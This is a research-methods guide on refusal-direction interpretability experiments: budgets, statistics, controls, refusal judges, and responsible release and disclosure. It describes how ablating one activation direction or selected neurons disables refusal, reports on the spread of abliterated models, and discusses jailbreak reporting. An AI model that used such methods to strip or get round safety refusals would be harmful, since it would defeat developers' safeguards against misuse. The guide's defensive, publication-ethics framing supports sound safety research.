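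The smallest model available may not show the behaviour being studied. *Does a single direction mediate refusal?* (Leung, 2026) replicated the 2024 experiment on a single GPU with 8 GB of memory, starting with Gemma 3 1B. That model refused only about 40% of harmful requests, below the 50% minimum Leung had set in advance. Leung kept the minimum and switched to Qwen2.5-1.5B, which refused all of them.

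### Sprints that end by default

Nanda recommends spending two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, then moving to sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint, the researcher decides whether to continue, and the default is to switch projects unless the work looks truly promising. He also recommends spending at least an hour after each project reviewing what went wrong and what to do differently.

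He applies the same idea within a project. Someone who has learned nothing in two hours should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends it is fine to pick another problem.

Changing projects by default helps researchers avoid staying on one for too long. After two weeks, a researcher has working code and a half-finished graph, so another week always seems reasonable. Under Nanda's rule, they continue only if the project justifies more time. The upstream-features project did, and one of its two researchers worked with their teaching assistant after the sprint to extend the experiments and write them up.

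The default works better for exploration than for a planned comparison. If an experiment needs 1,000 prompts, stopping at 300 because the early results look dull wastes those 300, and stopping because they look exciting is worse, since early results vary widely. Researchers should decide at the end of a sprint whether to run the full experiment, and if they do, they should run it to its planned size.

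It helps part-time researchers to estimate projects in hours. Two weeks of full-time work is about 80 hours, which would take two months for someone with ten free hours a week. A question that fits in 30 hours is a better choice for them.

AI agents can save much of the coding time. In *J-space, open models*, Elie describes letting Claude Fable run six interpretability experiments almost by itself. Elie was not an expert in the field and had no time to do the work by hand, and warned that a specialist might think the experiment designs made no sense. A plan that relies on an agent therefore needs to include time to read raw replies and check code, and a faster agent doesn't reduce that time.

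### Memory, and why replies cost more than activations

A parameter stored at 16 bits takes two bytes, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 GB for its weights. The activations needed for a refusal direction are tiny in comparison. For 256 prompts, 32 layers, 5 token positions and 4,096 dimensions, they take

256 × 32 × 5 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.34 GB

One difference-in-means vector for each layer and position makes 32 × 5 = 160 candidates, which take up about 1.3 MB in total. Saving the activations for every token of 500-token texts would take 34 GB, a hundred times the space needed to save them at five positions. Most projects can keep running averages instead and save almost no activations.

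Extraction is also fast, because the model processes all the tokens of a prompt in one pass. Generating a reply is slower, because the model writes one token at a time and the GPU has to read all 16 GB of weights from memory for each one. A card that reads 900 GB a second can do this about 56 times a second, so a single 1,000-token reply takes at least 18 seconds.

Generating many replies at once saves time because the GPU reads the weights once per step for all of them. Each reply needs memory for its own context, about 0.13 MB per token in Llama-3 8B. Thirty-two replies of 1,000 tokens need about 4 GB, which fits alongside the model on a 24 GB card.

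*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, November 2026), a study of how single words affect refusal, illustrates this imbalance. It combined 96 prompts with 48 words to find its direction, which took 4,608 forward passes and no generated replies. One of its behavioural tests used 321 prompts in four versions, with ten replies to each version. That makes 12,840 replies of up to 2,048 tokens, or about 6.4 million tokens in total if the average reply has 500.

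A judge model then has to read and grade every reply, and if it reasons before giving a verdict, it may write more than the model being tested did. Grading every reply three times triples the computation. Zhang and colleagues graded most replies once and used repeated grading, with three judges and two passes each, only for two samples, of 250 and 2,992 replies.

Shortening the replies saves the most computing time. An ordinary chat model usually shows within 200 tokens whether it is refusing, but a reasoning model needs room to finish its chain of thought. Testing all 160 candidate vectors with full replies on 32 prompts would take 5,120 replies before the main experiment began. The upstream-features project avoided this search by taking its layer and position from the existing recipe.

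### Where to run the model

Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* listed these hourly rates in November 2026. The last column gives a common model size whose 16-bit weights fit in the GPU's memory with some room to spare.

| GPU | Memory | Price per hour | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A5000 | 24 GB | $0.27 | 8 billion |
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | $0.50 | 8 billion |
| A40 | 48 GB | $0.59 | 14 billion |
| A100 PCIe | 80 GB | $2.09 | 32 billion |
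| H100 PCIe | 80 GB | $2.89 | 32 billion |
| B200 | 180 GB | $7.99 | 70 billion |

Twenty hours with an 8-billion-parameter model therefore cost $5 to $10, and twenty hours with a 70-billion-parameter model cost about $160. Prices vary a good deal between sellers. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual H100 rentals was at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

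Storage costs are easy to forget. Runpod charges $0.20 per gigabyte per month for a disk volume attached to a stopped machine, so leaving 100 GB of model files there costs $20 a month, more than the GPU time for a small project.

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger job, scoring the importance of individual neurons in models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. On one A100, computing the scores took under 15 minutes per model, but the full set of tests took three to nine hours. At the rate in the table, that is about 50 cents for the scores and $6 to $19 for the tests.

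Models too large to rent hardware for may be available free through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which hosts open-weight models and lets researchers read and change their activations remotely. Researchers write the experiment on their own computer with a Python package called NNsight, which sends it to NDIF's server to run (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*).

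According to NDIF's *Get Started*, access requires only a free key, and the hosted models include several sizes of Llama 3.1. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists the 405-billion-parameter version, whose weights alone would take up about 810 GB at 16 bits. The available models can change, so it is worth checking the status page before planning around one. It makes sense to develop the experiment on a small rented GPU and use the free service for one confirmation on a large model.

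Many recent open models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain separate blocks of weights called experts and pass each token through only a few of them. Modular, a company that makes software for running models, lists gpt-oss-20b as having 21 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active for each token. The active parameters roughly determine how much computation each token needs, but the GPU still has to hold all 21 billion, which take up 42 GB at 16 bits.

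Mixture-of-experts models are also awkward to interpret. Adding a vector to the residual stream can change which experts the next layer selects, so the result can mix the vector's direct effect with the effect of switching experts. Yamaguchi and colleagues still found refusal directions in GPT-OSS-20B, but explaining what computes them is harder. Nanda advises using a dense model if possible, meaning one in which every token passes through all the weights.

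### How many prompts are enough

A refusal rate measured on a few prompts moves about by chance. For n prompts and a refusal rate p, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 prompts and a rate of 50%, this is 0.098, or about 10 percentage points either way.

Comparing two conditions takes more prompts. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a difference that really exists. For 80% power to detect a difference d between two separate groups of prompts, each group needs about

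n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting a 5-point difference around a rate of 50% requires 0.5 × 7.84 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 prompts per group. A 20-point difference requires only 98. A study with 770 prompts per group has a 5-point margin of error, but it would miss a true 5-point difference half the time.

Using the same prompts in both conditions can sharply reduce the number of prompts needed, because only prompts whose outcome changes affect the comparison. Suppose an intervention makes the model refuse 7.5% of prompts that it used to answer and answer 2.5% that it used to refuse. The refusal rate again differs by 5 points, but about 310 prompts are enough for 80% power. If outcomes changed on 40% of the prompts, detecting the same difference would take about 1,250.

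Sampling ten replies per prompt is a poor substitute for more prompts. Replies to the same prompt tend to agree, and the effective number of independent observations is

nk / (1 + (k − 1)c)

where n is the number of prompts, k the number of replies to each and c the correlation between replies to the same prompt. With 100 prompts, ten replies each and a correlation of 0.8, the 1,000 replies are worth about 122 independent ones. Treating them as 1,000 would make the margin of error look almost three times too small.

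Zhang and colleagues handled this by resampling whole prompts when they computed their intervals. Repeated replies to a prompt are more useful for estimating a probability for each prompt, such as how often a model refuses a request that it answers in other runs.

A researcher with little money can also limit the search to large effects. Before running any model, Leung fixed a rule in code that ablation had to lower refusal by at least 50 points compared with no intervention and by at least 25 points compared with a random direction. Addition had to raise refusal by the same amounts.

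### Random directions of equal length

When an experiment adds a vector, the control should be a random vector of the same length. In Leung's replication, adding the refusal direction raised refusal of harmless requests from 16% to 84%, while with a random vector of equal length the rate was 9%. With newly drawn prompts and a newly computed direction, the rates were 94% for the refusal direction and 19% for the random vector.

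The same control is much weaker for ablation. Leung found that removing a random direction left refusal at 100%, and concluded that a disturbance of that size wasn't enough by itself. But ablation rescales the vector to length 1, so matching lengths changes nothing. The size of the disturbance depends on how much of the activation lies along the vector. In a model with 1,536 dimensions, a random direction typically accounts for under 3% of the activation's length, so removing it hardly disturbs the model. A fairer control would subtract a random vector of the same length as the component that ablating the refusal direction removes.

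Even when adding a direction, a random direction of equal length may not be a strict enough control. Zhang and colleagues computed a direction from the average change in activations when they appended a harm word to a prompt instead of a neutral word of the same length, such as "bomb" instead of "garden". Adding 1.5 times that change raised refusal by 4 to 39 points across eight models. Random directions of equal length, perpendicular to the real one, changed refusal by at most 2 points.

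They then used a harder control, matching the size of the effect on harmless prompts. They measured it with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the next-token probabilities before and after a change:

KL = the sum over tokens of p log(p/q)

Here p is a token's original probability and q is its new probability. If two tokens each start at 0.5 and move to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.02. If the probabilities don't change, it is 0. The random vectors had to be 1.7 to 4.7 times as strong as the real direction to cause the same divergence.

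Matching random directions by KL instead of length changed the results noticeably in some models. In one test, the team subtracted the direction to undo the effect of an inserted harm word. In Qwen3.5-9B, the real direction beat the equal-length random ones by 22 points but the KL-matched one by only 11. The real direction still did better in all eight models, so the finding holds, but matching length alone would have made it look twice as specific in that model. The KL-matched comparison used only one random direction per model, so repeating it with ten or twenty would show how much the results depended on chance.

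The right control depends on the intervention. Eswar and colleagues made models refuse by switching off selected neurons. As a control, they switched off the same number of random neurons in each layer, and refusal stayed near its original level. This rules out damage to those layers alone as the explanation. The equivalent control for the upstream-features project would be to add random features from the same layer at the same length.

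### Held-out prompts and several seeds

An experimenter who tests a direction on the prompts used to compute it may be measuring quirks of those prompts. Computing the direction, choosing a layer or strength, and testing the result therefore require separate sets of prompts.

Zhang and colleagues had to separate words as well as prompts. They divided both into four parts and computed the direction for each test from prompts and words that did not appear in that test. In a later comparison across models, 66 of the 130 test cases shared a prompt or a word with the data used to compute the direction. The team removed them and generated 72 new cases in all eight models. A newcomer can avoid this extra work by saving the split to a file on the first day.

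They also developed every procedure on one model and kept the other seven for confirmation. A project with limited time and compute can do the same with two models, using one to make decisions and the other for a single final run.

A random seed fixes the random choices in a run, usually including the prompts used to compute the direction, the random vectors used as controls, and the sampling of the model's replies. Repeating only the sampling shows little about whether the direction depends on a lucky set of prompts. Leung's second seed drew new prompts and recomputed the direction. Three such repeats are practical because extracting a direction takes little compute. If their results differ by 15 points, a 10-point effect isn't worth reporting.

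### What phrase matching misses

A search for stock phrases such as "I cannot" misses refusals worded differently and replies that change the subject without openly refusing. If it checks only the start of the reply, it can also miss a refusal that follows a friendly opening. And it wrongly counts "I cannot stress enough how important it is to stretch first" as a refusal.

Counting stock refusal phrases is most misleading when its errors differ between conditions. Steering often changes the wording of a reply, so the count can fall while the model still refuses.

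In Leung's replication, the unmodified Qwen model was scored as refusing 16% of ordinary instructions. That is a lot for harmless requests, and some of those replies may have been apologies for a missing attachment or an inability to browse the web. Reading twenty of them would be enough to tell.

A language model used as a judge does better, but it needs a written definition of refusal. Zhang and colleagues counted any reply in which the assistant states that it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked. This definition includes replies that refuse and then give the answer, but excludes replies that quietly change the subject. Researchers on another project might reasonably make the opposite choice in both cases, as long as they decide before grading.

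Three judge models agreed almost perfectly on these labels, and all six passes matched on 98% of 250 replies. This shows that the definition is clear, but three models can make the same mistake, and the replies came from only one of the eight models. The team checked a second classifier, GuardReasoner-8B, against human labels on 2,250 replies to XSTest prompts. It matched the human labels 95.1% of the time, compared with 97.9% agreement between two people.

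Even a 95% accurate classifier distorts low refusal rates. GuardReasoner recognised 95.9% of the refusals and 94.2% of the other replies. If a model truly refuses 10% of prompts, the expected measurement is

0.10 × 0.959 + 0.90 × 0.058 = 0.148

so 10% looks like 15%. At a true rate of 50%, the measurement would be 51%, and the distortion nearly disappears.

Checking the judge's labels by hand takes an afternoon. The experimenter draws equal numbers of replies from every condition, hides which condition each came from, and labels them as refusal, answer, partial answer or broken text. If 5 of 100 labels differ from the judge's, the judge's true error rate is probably between 2% and 11%, which is accurate enough to measure a 30-point effect but not a 3-point one. Errors concentrated in one condition are a reason to change the judge before looking at the main result.

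### A two-week plan with harmless prompts

The upstream-features project left a question that suits a first sprint. It found features for sexual content on the hugging prompt and for scams on the payment prompt, which are alarming topics as well as relevant ones. A sprint could test whether the scam feature also makes the model refuse to discuss hugging. If it does, the gradient may mostly be finding features that trigger refusal in any context.

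Zhang and colleagues give some reason to expect this. When they appended unrelated offensive words to harmless prompts, the refusal rate was 37 points higher than with neutral words. In nearly all the refusals, the model treated the extra word as part of the request. An added feature might work the same way.

The test compares giving each prompt its own top feature with giving it another prompt's top feature. Both conditions use the same set of features, so neither has more alarming ones overall.

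| Part | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | A prompt's own top feature causes refusal at least 10 points more often than a top feature borrowed from an unrelated prompt. |
| Model | Gemma-2-2b, with the public sparse autoencoder at layer 5 |
| Prompts | 280 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench that the model normally answers: 40 for a pilot and 240 for the test |
| Runs | One with no change, one with own features, three with differently shuffled borrowed features, three with random features |
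| Strength | The same length for every added vector, fixed in the pilot so that own and borrowed features together cause refusal about half the time |
| Labels | GuardReasoner-8B on every reply, plus 20 hand-labelled replies from each run with the condition hidden |
| Computing | 1,920 replies of up to 200 tokens, on one RTX 3090 |
| Budget | 20 GPU hours, about $10, and 80 working hours |

If own and borrowed features give different outcomes on 30% of prompts, 240 prompts give about 80% power to detect a 10-point difference. The replies come to at most 384,000 tokens. If the classifier writes 500 tokens of reasoning for each reply, grading adds 960,000 tokens and takes more computing time than the experiment. At a cautious 100 tokens a second, both take under four hours in total, which leaves more than 16 of the 20 hours for bugs and reruns.

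The first two days go to reproducing the hugging example. If the sexual-content feature doesn't cause a refusal there, the code probably has a bug. The pilot follows, and it can end the project in two ways:

- Own features cause refusal on fewer than 8 more of the 40 prompts than random features do. The original finding then doesn't extend well beyond its three hand-written prompts, and there is little left to explain.
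- The 40 prompts share fewer than ten different top features. Own and borrowed features would then often be the same, and the swap would test nothing.

If the pilot passes, the full test runs once. The expected margin of error on the difference is about 7 points. An interval entirely above zero would support the idea that relevance matters, and one entirely above 10 points would establish the claim as written. A developer could then use the gradient to look for the concept behind a particular mistaken refusal. However, the experiment only adds features, so it would not show which ones cause refusals in normal use.

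If the interval is entirely below 10 points, the project ends with a negative result. If borrowed features still clearly beat random ones, an alarming concept is probably enough to cause refusal even when it is unrelated to the request. An interval that includes both 0 and 10 is inconclusive, and Nanda's default then applies.

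## Presenting and releasing results so that they help defenders

Research on the refusal direction is dual-use, since it can help people protect models or misuse them. To show that refusal is fragile, an experimenter has to switch it off, which produces a working method for disabling it. Arditi and colleagues also made the change permanent by editing the model's weights, and other people could download a model edited this way.

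Helping defenders starts with the project's design, because careful wording can't change what the project produces. If the main output is a better way to remove refusal, an introduction about safety doesn't make it a safety result.

### Two versions of one project

Suppose a newcomer has two checkpoints of the same open-weight model, one trained on ordinary refusals and the other on refusals with varied openings. The newcomer could build either of these projects from them:

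| | Scored by harmful output | Scored by what a developer should change |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How can ablation get more harmful answers from these models? | Which training keeps more refusals after ablation? |
| What the experimenter adjusts | The ablation | The training |
| What stays fixed | The models | The published 2024 ablation |
| Main score | Share of harmful requests answered | Share of harmful requests refused, at equal over-refusal |
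| Best outcome | A more reliable way to remove refusal | Training that developers can adopt |

A project to improve refusal ablation and a project to make models resist it share most of their code, but they score results differently, and experimenters keep the changes that raise their score. Suppose that after ablation, checkpoint A refuses 20% of harmful requests and checkpoint B refuses 60%, with 5% over-refusal in both. Researchers studying resistance could recommend checkpoint B to developers, while those improving the attack would treat the same figures as success rates of 80% and 40% and spend their remaining weeks trying to raise the 40%.

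A defence that passes the fixed 2024 test still needs adaptive tests, and published ones are the best starting point. If the experimenter has to go beyond those, they can publish how much refusal survived and send the exact configuration privately to the people who built the defence. The drawback is that readers can't check that result.

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) moves from an attack-like finding to a defensive one. It identifies small sets of neurons that produce refusal in three base models. Switching these neurons off raised the share of harmful requests answered from 33–48% to 88–91%, a result that, on its own, would have been most useful to attackers.

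The team then limited safety training to those neurons, a method developers can try. Averaged across four training seeds, Llama-3-8B answered 5.5% of harmful requests, compared with 20.3% when the training changed the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

In their ethics statement, Arditi and colleagues argue that open-weight models were already open to misuse, because people knew that fine-tuning could remove refusal. They acknowledge that their method is simpler, costs less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model, and "marginally lowers the bar" for misuse. But they argue that it does not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, and that policy should be based on an accurate understanding of how weak current protections are.

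*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to test that argument. Attackers gain little from a publication if they already have the knowledge or can't apply it. Publication most helps attackers who can use a method but could not have discovered it. It helps defenders only if a fix exists and can be deployed to the systems at risk.

Publishing software flaws often helps defenders, because a vendor can write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Similarly, the developer of a hosted model can update, restrict or withdraw it, as Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test*. But developers can't do this to open weights on someone else's computer, so a defence discovered after release mainly protects the next model.

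Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another group would soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, everything gets published. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

Evidence from model-sharing sites suggests that ease of use affects how many models people release with refusal removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models of this kind posted between January 2024 and early March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. People posted about 89 a month until November 2025, when an automated tool replaced a procedure that had required knowledge of model internals. The rate then rose to about 338 a month. The 2024 method had been public for well over a year by then, so a new scientific discovery probably doesn't explain the increase.

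The tool doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of new models in early 2026, which leaves roughly 155 a month from other or unknown methods. That is still well above 89, although some of those models may be unlabelled products of the same tool.

New GitHub projects that use these models began to multiply in mid-2025, before the tool appeared, as the models became easier to install. 10a Labs classified 25% of 1,643 such projects as explicitly malicious, but it used a single pass by a language model and nobody checked the results by hand.

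Other counts also show that these models are easy to find. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. ThreatDown, a security vendor, counted 22 million downloads in 30 days across a similar number of models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had found 11,598 models with a different search, and Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of them. The totals depend on what each group counted, and a download is not evidence of harm.

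For ordinary ablation, these figures support Arditi and colleagues' position. Anyone who wants an open model that doesn't refuse can already download one, so a better explanation of the 2024 result would barely help them.

The figures are a reason to be careful with anything that makes removal easier or more reliable. According to Hadley's article in CTC Sentinel, removing refusal from the largest models with existing methods is uncertain and can degrade them. A method that solved those problems, or that broke one of the new training defences, would give attackers a capability they can't download today.

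### What to release

A project's outputs help different people, so each one needs its own release decision. Shevlane and Dafoe expect code to be most useful to less skilled attackers, because skilled ones can rebuild it from the paper. They expect trained weights to help those who can't afford the training.

| Output | What another researcher needs | What to withhold or share on request |
|---|---|---|
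| Code | Scripts that produce the reported numbers, with seeds and software versions | Anything that searches for stronger ablation or saves a modified model |
| Direction vectors | The prompts and the procedure for computing and choosing the vector | Vectors that defeat a defence |
| Modified weights | The exact public model and a description of the change | All models with refusal removed |
| Harmful completions | A label for each reply, plus the judge model and its instructions | The text, except for a sample shared with people checking the labels |
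| Prompt sets | Item numbers for public sets and the full text of new harmless prompts | New prompts that reliably get past refusal |

The 2024 code is public, so a follow-up can link to it and publish only its own measurements. The author can't rely on hosting sites to decide whether code should be released. According to the law firm Akerman, GitHub permits source code that could be misused, because such code has educational value and a net benefit to security.

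Withholding the direction vector for an ordinary chat model protects very little, since anyone with the 2024 code can recompute it. A "safety vector" isn't necessarily safe to share, because one that strengthens refusal when added may weaken it when removed.

Releasing modified weights offers the least scientific benefit for the risk. Ablation is fixed arithmetic on a public model, so other researchers can repeat it without downloading the modified weights. A release is also hard to reverse. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 repackaged copies of each original model, and reports that copies remained available after one prolific account disappeared from Hugging Face.

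Young required users to request access to some modified models but approved the requests automatically, withheld others because of licence terms, and released the rest openly, reasoning that comparable models were already available. Requiring requests does little to prevent misuse unless somebody reads them and can turn them down.

Weights trained to *resist* removal are different. Other researchers need them to test a defence, and without them have to repeat the training.

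Yu and colleagues released no harmful completions and scored replies automatically. Withholding the text makes the labels harder to check, which matters because Mishra and colleagues found in an audit that automatic labels can be badly wrong. Sharing a random sample of the completions with researchers who want to check the automatic scoring is a reasonable compromise.

**Prompt sets.** A short harmful request usually contains no harmful information, and the standard sets of these requests are already public. A prompt that reliably defeats refusal can help people misuse a model, so the paper can describe the type of prompt and report how often it worked without publishing the prompt itself.

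"Available on request" means little unless the paper says whom to contact, who qualifies and what they will receive. A newcomer who may leave the field should ask a supervisor or an institution to hold the files.

### Conference rules and ethics statements

The main conferences mostly require authors to think about misuse and explain their choices:

- NeurIPS, in its 2026 handbook, requires safeguards for released models with a high risk of misuse. Authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. They must give enough information to reproduce the results, but this can be a description of the code instead of the code itself. Violations can cost a paper its published status.
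- ICLR recommends an ethics statement of up to one page for 2027 submissions that raise concerns, including "potentially harmful insights". It also recommends a reproducibility statement and requires a statement on the use of AI. Authors can show their code to reviewers and area chairs alone.
- ICML's *Research Ethics* tells authors to identify risks directly associated with their methods and give reasons for their decisions. They needn't cover every speculative use of a general method.
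- ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to language-processing conferences, suggests measures such as gated model releases and publishing defences alongside attacks.

NeurIPS also has a category for negative results, with a high bar for acceptance. A careful study of why a promising defence failed could fit there.

A useful ethics statement compares the new work with what attackers already have. Arditi and colleagues do this by comparing their method's cost and requirements with those of fine-tuning.

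Yu and colleagues admit that their ablation is "in principle an uncensoring recipe", but add that it needs access to the weights. That is hardly a barrier for an open-weight model, since anyone can download the weights. They withhold the harmful replies but publish their code and document the ablation, so the method is still available to others. A stronger statement would explain why the benefit to defenders justifies releasing that code.

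### Reporting a flaw to a developer

Most refusal projects produce nothing that needs an urgent report. Developers already know that ablation works on ordinary open-weight models. A private report to the developer makes sense if a project finds a jailbreak that works on a hosted model or shows that an advertised protection does not work.

Researchers may struggle to find somewhere to report a jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting them. Both run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers have to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement to take part.

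Anthropic also has an unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, which requires no such agreement and lets researchers publish once they have coordinated the timing. OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from its public safety programme but runs private campaigns for some types of harm.

Other developers offer less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Barton-Cooper once emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* listed no reward programme at DeepSeek, a major maker of open-weight models.

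Anyone who plans to publish should read a programme's non-disclosure agreement before submitting anything to it. Participants in Anthropic's programme on weapons-related jailbreaks need the company's consent to discuss even jailbreaks it has fixed.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer option, a shared reporting form. Only three of the 12 existing reporting systems it compares allowed anonymous reports. The form has six required fields and creates a report that the researcher can download or send to several recipients. The planned recipients include developers, Hugging Face and CERT, a centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws. The demo described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* could send reports to only a few organisations, so a direct email may still be necessary.

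However a researcher reports a flaw, the report should give the model's exact version, how the researcher accessed it, the steps to reproduce the flaw, and any plans to publish. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms omit publication plans, although recipients need to know them to set priorities.

Sexual material involving children, real or synthetic, needs separate handling because possessing it, or even submitting it as evidence, can be illegal. The reporting form directs people to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting a report.

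### Writing the claim

An abstract should begin with the safety question so that readers know how to use the result. The main finding should come next, along with any increase in over-refusal or loss of general ability. The abstract should then give the limits of the evidence and the action a defender should take.

The abstract of *SafeEvo* covers the trade-offs better than most. It reports that training only the refusal neurons lowered harm by 63% and over-refusal by 58% relative to ordinary safety training, while keeping 99.6% of the original models' capabilities. In absolute terms, the share of harmful requests answered fell from 6.9% to 2.5%, averaged over the main tests.

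The results are worse on XSTest, which pairs harmless prompts with unsafe ones. In all six comparisons of the two kinds of training, across three models and two training methods, the version that refused fewer harmless prompts also answered more unsafe ones. In one Qwen comparison, the new training cut over-refusal from 35% to 18% but raised the share of unsafe prompts answered from 1% to 36%. On this test, the method mostly replaced one kind of error with the other, and a developer would want to see that in the abstract.

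The 2024 abstract shows how framing can put the attack first. It presents the work as a "novel white-box jailbreak method" and stresses how little the method harms a model's other abilities. The same evidence supports a different version:

> We test whether refusal training still protects open-weight chat models when someone can change their internal activations. In 13 models of up to 72 billion parameters, removing one direction from the activations made the models rarely refuse harmful requests. Average scores for knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell by less than 1%, but every model did worse on a test of common misconceptions. Larger and later models may behave differently. Developers should not rely on refusal training alone to prevent misuse of released weights, and before release they should measure how often a model still refuses harmful requests after this direction is removed.

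The rewritten abstract leaves out over-refusal because the paper doesn't propose a defence. A paper that did would need to report the over-refusal rate alongside the reduction in harm. The abstract still states plainly that removing one direction disables refusal, because reviewers can't judge the risk of a method if the abstract hides it.
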